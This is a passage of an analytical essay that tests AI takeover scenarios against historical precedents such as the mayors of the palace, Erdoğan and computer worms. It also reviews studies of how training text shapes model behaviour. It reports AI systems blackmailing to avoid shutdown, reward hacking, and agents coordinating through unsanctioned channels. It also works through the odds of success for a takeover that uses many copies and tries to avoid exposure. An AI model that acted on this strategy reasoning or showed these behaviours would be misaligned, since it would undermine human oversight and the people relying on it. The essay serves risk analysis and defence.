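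Shutting down a system is also different from running it. Plotters want the radio station to stay on the air so that they can speak through it, and a ruler wants the grid to work. Hackers working for states have interrupted countries' infrastructure remotely, but they have not used such attacks to govern a country. An AI that only caused blackouts would frighten people without giving them any reason to obey it. This problem never comes up in AI 2027 because the owners of the infrastructure ask the AI to run it.

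### Power that rulers hand over

Agent-5 gains power mainly by becoming indispensable. Within a few months of its release to senior officials, losing it would disable them as much as losing both their computers and their closest friend. By mid-2028 it must still ask permission for major decisions, but the authorities nearly always agree.

The mayors of the palace did something similar in the Frankish kingdoms, which covered much of what is now France and western Germany. They began as managers of the king's household. During the seventh century they gained control of royal lands, appointments and access to the king, and later they led the army. By the early eighth century they governed in the name of the Merovingian kings. When one king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty. Charles's sons, facing revolts, put another Merovingian on it in 743. In 751 one of them, Pippin,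 asked the pope whether the man who held power should also have the title of king. He then sent the last Merovingian to a monastery and took the throne himself.

The Frankish mayors of the palace gained power by doing a ruler's work, but they are only a partial precedent for Agent-5. They were great landowners with armed followers, and their office took more than a century to eclipse the kings. Agent-5 starts without land or soldiers and takes about a year. Its speed could help it by leaving people no time to react, but slowness helped the mayors, because each generation of Franks grew up thinking the arrangement was normal.

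The Japanese shoguns are a weaker match. The imperial court made Minamoto no Yoritomo shogun in 1192, and for most of the next seven centuries military governments ruled in the emperor's name. But Yoritomo had already won a civil war, so the court was recognising power he had taken by force. His successors soon lost control to the Hōjō family, who ruled as regents for the shogun. The Hōjō are closer to Agent-5, since they gained control over people who already had an army. They also kept the old titles in place, as the AIs do in AI 2027, where human leaders remain in charge in name after the AIs take over.

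The captive emperors of Mexico and Peru also lent their authority to someone else, but under threat. The Merovingians and the Japanese court mostly didn't need guarding, so the arrangement took less effort to maintain.

### Taking power by legal steps

Hitler's appointment as chancellor combined delegation with propaganda. Adena and colleagues attribute it to a miscalculation in talks between Hindenburg and former chancellor Franz von Papen that were meant to constrain the Nazis. Only two other Nazis joined Hitler in the first cabinet, and Papen thought the conservatives could control them. Less than two months later, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's approval. By that summer the Nazis had outlawed every other party.

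Papen made much the same mistake as OpenBrain's committee, which keeps Agent-4 running because it believes a few fixes have made it safe. But Hitler already had a third of the vote and a large private army, and could have caused serious trouble if Hindenburg had refused him, whereas the committee could still have switched Agent-4 off.

Modern leaders who expand their power usually do so gradually. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls this method executive aggrandizement in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). An elected leader weakens the checks on his power one at a time, through new laws, referendums and court appointments, and can present each step as democratic. Her main examples are Turkey under Erdoğan and Ecuador under Rafael Correa. Opponents find it hard to choose a moment to resist, because no single step looks like the end of democracy.

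After the failed 2016 coup in Turkey, Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, and his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In 2017 voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that gave the president far more power. The coup attempt gave Erdoğan a reason for measures that would have been much harder to justify before it. An AI that provoked a clumsy attack on itself might benefit in the same way.

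These leaders are a full precedent for taking power in small legal steps. An AI could copy them only in part, since they held elected office and could sign the decrees themselves. It would have to get officeholders to sign them, as Agent-5 does with its advice. This makes a takeover slower and gives people more chances to refuse, but it also makes every step appear to come from a familiar person.

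### The successes people remember

Gaining power through delegation has some of the best precedents of any move in the takeover stories, but nobody knows how often it works. Orbach notes that scholars rarely study failed coups, which is why Singh's data and Powell and Thyne's list are so useful. Even these omit plots that police broke up or plotters abandoned before acting. No such list exists for delegated power. Historians had little to write about a steward who served his king faithfully for thirty years and then retired, or about most of the stewards whom kings dismissed for wanting too much.

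Some failed attempts are recorded. About a century before Pippin, a mayor of the palace called Grimoald put his own son on the throne. The son lasted only a few years, and rival Franks executed Grimoald. In Ecuador, Correa left office in 2017 and handed over to an ally, Lenín Moreno, who turned against him. Voters then restored the term limits that Correa's supporters had removed. If an AI could design a loyal successor, it could avoid Correa's problem in a way that no politician has been able to.

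Winners also shape the accounts that survive. The best-known picture of the last Merovingians, as long-haired figureheads who travelled in an ox-cart, comes from Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne. He had good reason to make the old kings look useless and the change of dynasty inevitable. A person or model that learned about delegation from such histories would probably think it easier than it is. The record of bribery has the opposite bias, because it consists mostly of schemes that were exposed.

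Otto von Bismarck's dismissal is perhaps the clearest case of a ruler taking power back from a servant who seemed indispensable. Bismarck had run Prussia and then Germany for almost 28 years when Emperor Wilhelm II forced him to resign in March 1890. Wilhelm could do this because the army and the civil service kept working without Bismarck. Officials who had let an AI replace their staff as well as their chancellor would have far fewer people to keep the government running if they tried to remove it.

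## Steps with weak or no human precedent: self-copying, speed and coordination without bodies

To remove Bismarck from power, Wilhelm II had to dismiss only one man. The AIs in the takeover scenarios run as thousands of copies, think much faster than people and have no bodies to arrest. Human history has few precedents for this, and the closest often involve machines.

### Self-copying

Copies matter in all five scenarios, and Karnofsky's has the most. In Cold Takes, he calculates that several hundred million copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, an ancestor of Agent-4, might be able to hack into servers and install copies of itself if it escaped, though nobody knows how well it would manage over the following weeks.

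Human movements can grow only by recruiting. The Bolshevik party had perhaps 24,000 members in February 1917 and more than 200,000 by October, doubling about every two and a half months. That is very fast for a party, but someone had to persuade each recruit, and the recruits kept their own opinions and couldn't do Lenin's job. A copy of an AI, by contrast, can do whatever the original can as soon as it starts running.

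Computer worms are the closest precedent for self-copying. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. The idea apparently came from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). A few years later, researchers at Xerox built useful, well-behaved worms and credited Brunner with the name.

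On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that reached an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 of the about 60,000 computers then on the internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that most copies checked whether another copy was already running on the same machine, but one in seven never did. Copies piled up until some machines stopped working. Morris couldn't call the worm off. He telephoned a friend, who posted an anonymous warning explaining how to stop it, but the overloaded network delayed the message for more than 24 hours.

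The Slammer worm of January 2003 was far faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, tracked it partly by recording traffic sent to unused internet addresses. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red, a 2001 worm. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At the initial rate, it would have passed 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but the copies sent so much traffic that they slowed each other down. Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone caused cancelled flights and cash-machine failures.

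These worms could spread, but they lacked nearly everything else that makes a copy of Sable dangerous. Each had a fixed set of ways to break in and couldn't infect a machine on which none of them worked. They used infected machines for little except spreading further. Slammer was also only 376 bytes. Sable's weights take up eight terabytes, about 20 billion times as much, and would have taken more than a week to send over a good server's 100-megabit connection in 2003. Sable also needs expensive processors to run, while Slammer ran on any computer with the right flaw.

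*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out an approach to each machine, rather than relying on a fixed set of tricks. In 15 week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4, and the longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. It also exploited security flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, so it didn't depend entirely on what the model had already learned. The researchers say on their site, CleverHans, that the model needs only one graphics processor and no AI company's service.

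However, the conditions favoured the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, and that ordinary measures such as fixing flaws and isolating machines would still stop the worm from spreading.

*"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic have warned that small models could clone themselves onto televisions and household appliances. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems", which is fair as far as spreading goes. But a model small enough to fit on a television probably couldn't plan a takeover, so worms are only a partial precedent for Sable's copying, which has no human precedent.

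### How copying changes the odds of familiar steps

Copying also makes a difference to steps that people have taken many times, because one copy can try again where another has failed. Suppose a takeover needs eight steps, and a single try at each has an 80% chance of success. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 17%. If the AI gets *k* independent tries at each of *n* steps, and each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing them all is

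$$\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^n$$

With three tries per step, this comes to 94%. The extra tries make an unlikely plan likely to succeed, even though no copy is better at any of the steps.

The result depends heavily on what happens when a try fails. Suppose each failed try has a 50% chance of exposing the plot, which ends it. The AI then completes a step if it succeeds at once, or if it fails unnoticed and succeeds later:

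$$0.8 + (0.1 \times 0.8) + (0.1^2 \times 0.8) = 0.888$$

Over eight steps that gives 39%. Further tries would hardly help, because by then nearly all the remaining risk is exposure.

| Tries at each step | Chance of completing all eight |
|---|---|
| One | 17% |
| Three, independent | 94% |
| Three, but half of all failures come from a flaw that every copy has | 43% |
| Three, but if one copy fails they all do | 17% |
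| Three in turn, each failure with a 50% chance of exposure | 39% |
| Three at once, each failure with a 50% chance of exposure | 8% |

If failures can expose the plot, an AI would do better to use one copy than all three at once, because the extra copies could fail and expose it even at steps where one copy would have succeeded. Holding the other copies back gives up some of the advantage of having them.

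The tries may not be independent either. Copies share the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. If a bank clerk notices something odd about one copy's imitation of a customer, the next copy's imitation will probably have the same flaw. A failed try can also change the next one's chance of success, as when an official who has refused a bribe becomes suspicious of every later offer.

An AI with spare copies might be able to make three attempts to seize power in one afternoon. People can also try again after failing, but it takes them longer. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte attempted coups in France in 1836 and 1840, went to prison after the second, escaped, won the presidency in 1848 and seized full power in a third coup in 1851.

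The 80% figure is invented, and there is no historical record for estimating the odds of steps that nobody has taken. If seven of the steps each had an 80% chance of success per try and the eighth had only 5%, three independent tries at each step would give the whole plan about a 13% chance of success.

People also often multiply probabilities to argue that AI is less dangerous than it sounds. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, discusses a version about timing, in which several uncertain developments might each take decades. Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, calls the objection reasonable but finds it hard to choose numbers that put the chance of the worst outcome within ten years below 5–10%.

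### Speed

*AI 2027* describes 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that, by September 2027, think about 50 times as fast as people, so they experience a year every week. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects something similar in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world's slower responses might slow them down.

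In Petrograd in 1917, about sixteen hours passed between Lenin's announcement that the government had fallen and the arrest of its ministers. If Lenin had thought at 50 times human speed, he would have had the equivalent of 33 days to think in that time, but his soldiers would still have had to walk to the Winter Palace at normal speed.

Thinking faster therefore helps more when more of the plan consists of thinking. If a human conspiracy takes 100 days, half of them spent thinking and half waiting for other people, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast needs 51 days. If 90 of the days are thinking, it needs about 12. *AI 2027* allows for this in its research forecast. In that scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed, but the company's research goes only four times as fast, partly because the computers can't run experiments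 any quicker.

Conspirators have often won by acting before anyone could respond, but no person has ever thought 50 times as fast as an opponent. The nearest cases again involve machines. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost almost $1 trillion in market value and rebounded within half an hour. Chin attributes the crash to one very large sell order followed by selling from high-frequency trading programs. An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

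The flash crash is only a partial precedent for a fast takeover, because nobody planned it or gained control of anything through it. The exchanges could also undo much of the damage because they still had the authority to cancel trades. An AI taking over would presumably try to remove that kind of authority first. As Chin points out, the market collapsed in minutes, but traders had spent years handing their work over to programs. A fast takeover might also follow a slow handover that looks just as ordinary.

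Speed also affects who can defend against an attack. Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but this did nothing to limit the infection because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) calls the human response "ineffective", and the same group's earlier report concludes that defences against fast worms have to be automatic. People can design a simple defence such as a trading pause in advance. Against an AI that adapts, the automatic defence might have to be another AI, and in several of the scenarios the defenders can't trust their own AI systems.

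### Coordination without bodies

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes that AIs would work together against people, rather than trying to show it, and asks what would follow. He compares AIs that behave well while they wait for an opportunity to people before a civil war or revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to act together. But those people live near one another and can pick up weapons when the time comes.

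Leaderless online movements are a closer match. In September 2025 young people in Nepal protested against corruption and a ban on social media, and police shot some of them. The prime minister resigned on 9 September. A group with more than 100,000 members on the chat platform Discord debated who should replace him and favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. The president swore her in on 12 September.

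The Nepalese protest is good evidence that strangers can choose a leader online, but it is only a partial precedent for coordination without bodies. Crowds had filled the streets and set fire to the parliament building, more than 70 people died in the unrest, and the army and the president had to accept the protesters' choice. Hong Kong's protesters also chose tactics through online polls in 2019 and kept going for months, but the police stayed loyal to the government and the protesters won little beyond the withdrawal of one bill.

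Amodei doubts that an AI would need a physical presence to control events. He notes that people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met in person. Most employees of a large company do this, but they have usually met a manager, and courts will enforce their contracts. Employers have much less control without such institutions, as Russian handlers found with the saboteurs they hired through messaging apps.

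### Whether copies want the same thing

AI copies could coordinate much better than protesters if they all had the same aim, but having the same weights doesn't guarantee that they will. Two copies of a chess program will try to beat each other because each plays for its own side. The same happens with any goal that refers to the copy itself. If each copy wants to keep running and only one processor is free, they are rivals. Copies agree automatically only if they want the same outcome in the world, such as nobody being able to retrain their model.

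In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because it happens constantly in their work, but the collective tries to survive and grow, much as companies do. This would remove a problem that most human plots have, which is that members fear being punished if the plot fails. In the earlier example of officers deciding whether to join a coup, an officer with no strong loyalties needed better than two-in-three odds of success. Without the extra punishment for failed rebels, he would need only better than even odds.

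Amodei is sceptical that models pursue one coherent goal. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found them far more psychologically complicated, with many humanlike motives picked up in pretraining, and that models can behave differently in different circumstances. Developers might also train groups of copies for different jobs. But he expects models to become more coherent over time, because long tasks require it. The copies in the scenarios could therefore share aims, but being identical does not guarantee that they will.

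Copying also gives defenders a method that no police force has ever had. OpenBrain's safety team can put Agent-3 in a tempting situation, erase its memory and repeat the test with different details. The team can also present a plan to Agent-3 as OpenBrain's work, wipe its memory, present the same plan as a competitor's, and see whether its assessment changes. Zhitomirsky could tell the Russian police what Lenin had said to him, but capturing a copy would be like having Lenin himself to question repeatedly. But *AI 2027* acknowledges that a clever enough AI may guess it is being tested.

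### Shaping one's own training or successor

Sable repeats certain thoughts so that the next day's training will strengthen them, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. In *AI 2027*, part of the difficulty is philosophical, because Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and has to decide which are its real goals. Alexander describes a similar worry in Sable's story, where Sable puts off improving itself all the way to superintelligence because it can't be sure the result would share its aims.

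Rulers have tried to produce loyal servants by other means. For several centuries the Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and converted them to Islam. They trained many of them as soldiers, called Janissaries, who were supposed to be loyal only to the sultan. The system gave the sultans an excellent army, but in 1622 the Janissaries overthrew Osman II, who reportedly wanted to replace them, and he was dead within days.

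The sultans controlled how the boys grew up, but they couldn't inspect or directly change what the boys wanted. Dictators who name their sons as heirs have the same problem. No human ruler has designed the mind of a successor, and no student has secretly chosen which thoughts a teacher's methods would strengthen.

An AI that used today's training methods would still be in something like the sultans' position, because developers can't yet reliably check what aims their training has produced. Agent-4 avoids this problem by working out how its own mind functions and then rewriting much of it as readable code. The story outlines a research programme for doing this, but no one has carried it out on a model anywhere near that capable.

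### Ruling without workers or soldiers

Oil-rich rulers have come closest to ruling without relying on their own subjects. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and the government has also hired foreign soldiers. But these rulers still depend on people, because foreign workers can leave and mercenaries can change sides.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 directs factories that are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* estimates that this robot economy could double in about a year even without trading with people. It bases this partly on how quickly countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, and partly on an estimate that a modern car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. Those factories relied on human workers and outside suppliers, so they are precedents for growing quickly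 but not for growing without people. Ruling without human workers or soldiers therefore has no precedent either.

An AI that can't maintain its hardware without people has to keep them alive and working. Alexander explains that Sable doesn't kill everyone immediately because its data centres would stop if nobody maintained them. It first causes a slower epidemic, which leads people to deploy AI and robots throughout the economy. A takeover could stall at this step even if every earlier step had a full human precedent.

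Needing people also restrains a ruler. Montesinos limited his violence in Peru, probably because he wanted others to keep dealing with him. An AI that could run everything with robots would not have that reason to hold back, so the record of human rulers is a poor guide to how it would behave after taking power.

### Two opposite conclusions from a missing precedent

One can argue that a step without a close human precedent makes a takeover less likely, because the AI has nothing to imitate, or that it makes the step more dangerous, because defenders have nothing to learn from. Both arguments can be right, since the danger depends on the chance that an AI manages the step multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it. Novelty may lower the first chance and raise the second. If it halved the first and doubled the second, the danger would stay the same.

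The first hours of the Morris worm support the more alarming argument. Few people had heard of worms, and Spafford, a computer security expert at Purdue University, at first mistook the problem there for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. A message explaining the problem was already waiting for him on the overloaded machine. But researchers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, and others followed that evening. Their work was easier because they could take captured copies apart and the worm did nothing in response.

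Having a precedent did surprisingly little for defenders. In 2003 Spafford complained that they were still facing many of the same problems 15 years after the Morris worm. Slammer had spread that January by exploiting the same general kind of programming mistake as one of Morris's methods, even though Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. If defenders don't use the experience they have, lacking it makes less difference than the alarming argument implies. Some defences also don't depend on experience, such as isolating machines, which works against a new worm as well as an old one.

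The sceptic's argument is weak for steps such as self-copying, which a model may have read about or practised in training. It is stronger for running a country without workers, which is much harder to practise.

### The chess argument

Yudkowsky has long argued that people couldn't foresee a superintelligent AI's moves, and compares it to a much stronger chess player. You can't predict such a player's moves, because then you would play just as well, but you can predict that you will lose. *AI 2027* applies the same analogy to its own later guesses. If the analogy holds, we can learn little about a real takeover by comparing the published steps with history, because a real takeover might use none of them.

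Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is. Chess players start with equal pieces, but in a conflict with an AI, people would start with the armies, the power stations and the off switch. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time should beat the best chess program, even without foreseeing all its moves. A defender of the argument can reply that the AI would wait until it had more pieces, as most of the fictional AIs do. But then the earlier, slower steps matter again, and many of those have precedents.

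Chess programs also have advantages that an AI planning a takeover would lack. They have the exact rules, can compute the position that follows from any move, and can play millions of practice games. Sutton's exception for mathematics would cover chess for the same reason. Nobody has a complete set of rules for how a defence ministry will react to a forged message, and an AI that predicted the reaction wrongly might not get a second attempt.

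Amodei criticizes the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AIs seek power, and his criticism also applies to arguments of this type. He thinks people who don't work on AI systems every day badly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about AI turn out to be wrong. He still thinks a system that is intelligent, coherent and hard to control is dangerous, even if nobody can tell a specific story about what it will do.

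The chess argument is also very hard to test. Even if critics find a flaw in every proposed plan, defenders of the argument can answer that the AI would think of a better one.

Whatever plan an AI chose, it would need processors to run on, electricity to power them, and people or robots to keep both working. Defenders can watch over all of these without knowing the plan.

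## What training supplies for steps no human has taken

An AI has no human example of self-copying to imitate, but its training may include stories about AIs that copy themselves, or tasks that involve something similar. In a takeover story posted on an online forum, an AI combines what it learned from texts and from tasks. It has learned from biographies of successful people that money is a major part of power, and from newspapers that some hackers have made billions. Its developer then trains it to maximise a company's profits. When the AI tries hacking a small bank, it makes so much money that training strengthens whatever led it to do so. It also knows from earlier programming tasks that extra copies of itself get a job done faster, so it starts one on someone else's computers.

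The AI in this story has gained the idea of a step, the inclination to take it and the skill to carry it out. Having the idea means knowing that the step is possible and what it might achieve. Having the inclination means tending to take the step when there is an opportunity. Training can supply any of these without the others. For example, most people who read crime novels learn ways to commit murder without wanting to commit one.

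### Ideas from fiction and manuals

Training data can at least supply ideas for steps no human has taken. Amodei points out that models train on many science-fiction stories in which AIs rebel against humanity. Fiction apparently also gave people the idea of the computer worm.

Text about AI is also common. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) searched for it with a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. Much of that was presumably harmless, because the list was meant to catch general discussion of AI as well as evil machines. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) observes that the real AIs described in pretraining text are overwhelmingly well-behaved chatbots, while discussions of future superintelligence focus heavily on what could go wrong. The text therefore gives a model different descriptions of how it would behave, depending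 on which kind of AI it classes itself as.

The takeover scenarios have also become training text more directly. Tice and colleagues gave a language model a passage from AI 2027 in which Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself, and the model turned it into a question about whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to its developers or secretly to itself. For each of 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the researchers generated an average of 2,780 documents in which an AI makes the bad choice and 2,815 in which it makes the good one. They have released the documents publicly, so a model can now be trained on thousands of accounts of an AI making that choice.

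Technical writing covers coordination in more practical detail than fiction does. *Redefining the Pareto Frontier with AWX, a Swarm-Native Agent Orchestration* (2026) cites a paper from the first international conference on multi-agent systems, in 1995, and a 2003 study of how diversity within a group of classifiers relates to the group's accuracy. The 2003 study is relevant to the blind spots that identical copies share. *EffGen* (2026) explains how to run several agents at once and combine their answers, and notes that the job takes as long as the slowest agent plus coordination time.

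But manuals like these assume that the computers' owner wants the job done. Stories about rebellious AIs drop that assumption but rarely explain how the machines accomplish anything. A model that used both would still have to work out how to coordinate its copies while hiding them from the people who run the computers.

### Whether reading about bad AIs makes a model worse

Amodei suggests that stories of rebellion could shape how models expect to behave and so lead them to rebel. He adds that a model might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's goals.

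Tice and colleagues tested the general idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Only the material about AI differed between the models. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

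The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations drawn from articles but not the 1,503 drawn from a textbook.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
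|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make a small model choose worse, since removing it helped on both sets of questions. The extra documents about bad AIs had a much weaker effect, adding six points to the rate of bad choices in the situations they described and nothing in the others. Choosing at random would produce 50% bad choices, so a rate of 51% is hardly evidence that the model is disposed to choose badly. The documents about good AIs had a far larger effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover.

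An earlier Anthropic experiment used text that was less like a set of examples. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues defined two sets of documents by what they claimed about Anthropic's model Claude. One set claimed that Claude often reward hacks, which means scoring well on a task by a method its designers didn't intend. The other claimed that it never does, and neither set showed how to reward hack.

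In the largest model, the first set of documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second set lowered it to 3.5%. Claude Haiku, a smaller commercial model, showed a similar pattern, but one mid-sized model didn't get worse after reading that Claude cheats. More serious cheating remained very rare. When a flaw in a programming task's grading code let a model replace the test, Haiku tried to do so in 0.09% of cases after reading the first set, compared with 0.02% without it.

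A forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, concludes from this experiment that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make those outcomes more likely. If so, takeover scenarios published as warnings could make a takeover more likely. But Hu and colleagues used roughly 150 million tokens of documents that all made the same claim about one named model. A single story on the web, surrounded by objections, would presumably have much less effect.

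### What later training undid

Companies train models further between pretraining and release, so an inclination picked up from text has to survive that training to appear in the released model. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, realistic later training eliminated or nearly eliminated attempts to replace the tests, and it removed nearly all the extra deception. Some milder effects remained, such as a greater tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear, but they were small and depended on the training method.

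Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same later training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model whose early training included text about good AIs. Surprisingly, the model with extra documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

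This later training didn't include reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which the strongest models now go through. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added that stage. OpenAI trained versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice's documents, either all good or all bad. It then trained those versions with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. It left out safety training so that any effect of the documents would be easier to see.

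On Tice's own questions, the versions still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations, both versions generally behaved at least as well as one trained on neither set. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant overall difference between the three. One possible explanation is that training on stories about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories end, which helps it learn good conduct later.

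Anthropic has given pretraining more of the blame. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a test where this would prevent their shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that when the model was given tools, it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on pretraining text about AIs. In a related test, Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

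They then trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour.

Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), slightly overstates this evidence. Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction is the most likely source, and they didn't retrain a model without it. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad. Tice's filtered model is closer to a direct test, and it still made the bad choice in 31% of the article situations. Some of those choices were probably guesses. Others may reflect writing about people,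 who also try to gain resources and avoid being replaced.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's documents explained why its model should act in certain ways, whereas OpenAI's were fictional scenarios about other AIs. Anthropic also then trained its model against harmful behaviour, a step OpenAI deliberately left out. OpenAI's version of the blackmail test was also one of the few tests in which the model trained on good documents did better than the one trained on bad ones.

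### How reading changes what practice teaches

Text can change what a model learns next, even where the text's direct effect fades. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them the same further training. The models could end up with different values.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Adding one line to the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the models still cheated more than 99% of the time. The proposed explanation is that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat picks up other bad behaviour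 too, unless its instructions break the association.

Hu and colleagues found something similar in a side experiment. Ordinary training had almost completely suppressed the effect of the documents about cheating. But when the researchers put the models in a simple environment that rewarded cheating, those trained on the documents reasoned about reward much more than those that weren't. A takeover story could likewise have no noticeable effect until the model is in a situation that rewards one of the story's steps.

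Practice can also create an inclination without a story, as happens to the bank-robbing AI in the forum scenario. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often. But practice can improve behaviour too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and found that it carried over to subjects outside the training.

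### Skill from working in teams

One objection is that a description doesn't give anyone a skill, as Dylan Earl's bungled arson attack suggests. In Tice's experiment, small models only chose between two written options, and the researchers say that they measured "propensities rather than execution". The experiment therefore didn't show that reading makes a model more capable of taking over.

But models no longer have to learn these skills from descriptions, because developers now train them to work in teams. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 other agents through as many as 1,500 steps. The reward *r* in this training had three parts:

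$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first part rewards doing the task well, the second rewards dividing the work among agents that run at the same time, and the third rewards finishing the pieces. Moonshot reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ as training went on. The model therefore got extra credit for using a team while it was learning how, and later its reward depended mostly on whether the team did the job well. No human commander has been able to practice by fighting the same battle over and over and getting a score after each attempt.

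A team of AI agents doesn't need a commander. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents learned to bid for the next turn. In one game, a team had to make an iron pickaxe. When it needed a crafting table, the agent that specialised in crafting bid 0.8 and won the turn over a woodcutter that bid 0.2. Larger groups performed better and coped better with disruption.

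Agents also coordinate in some ways that nobody asked for. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to put mathematical proofs into computer-checkable form, the lead agent gave each helper a separate set of files so that they wouldn't overwrite one another's work, though the researchers hadn't suggested it. The agent could have learned this from practice or from text about how people run software projects, since any competent manager would do the same.

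OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a developer's view of how such skills can spread. In part of its training, OpenAI lets models delegate work to other agents and talk to them. In rare cases during training, agents without these tools used other channels to collaborate. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from the team training. Serious cases became more common during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the July attack. METR (2026) reports that agents in that attack coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. Training another model without team training would be a good test of OpenAI's explanation.

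Coordination still has limits. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran three agents in parallel on machine-learning problems. The best of their answers was better than a single agent's, but the agents were so much worse at picking it out that their final submission was only about as good as the single agent's. This is a problem for an AI that relies on many copies trying the same thing. Extra attempts at writing a convincing forgery don't help much if the AI can't tell which one will convince people.

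### Speed, copies and successors

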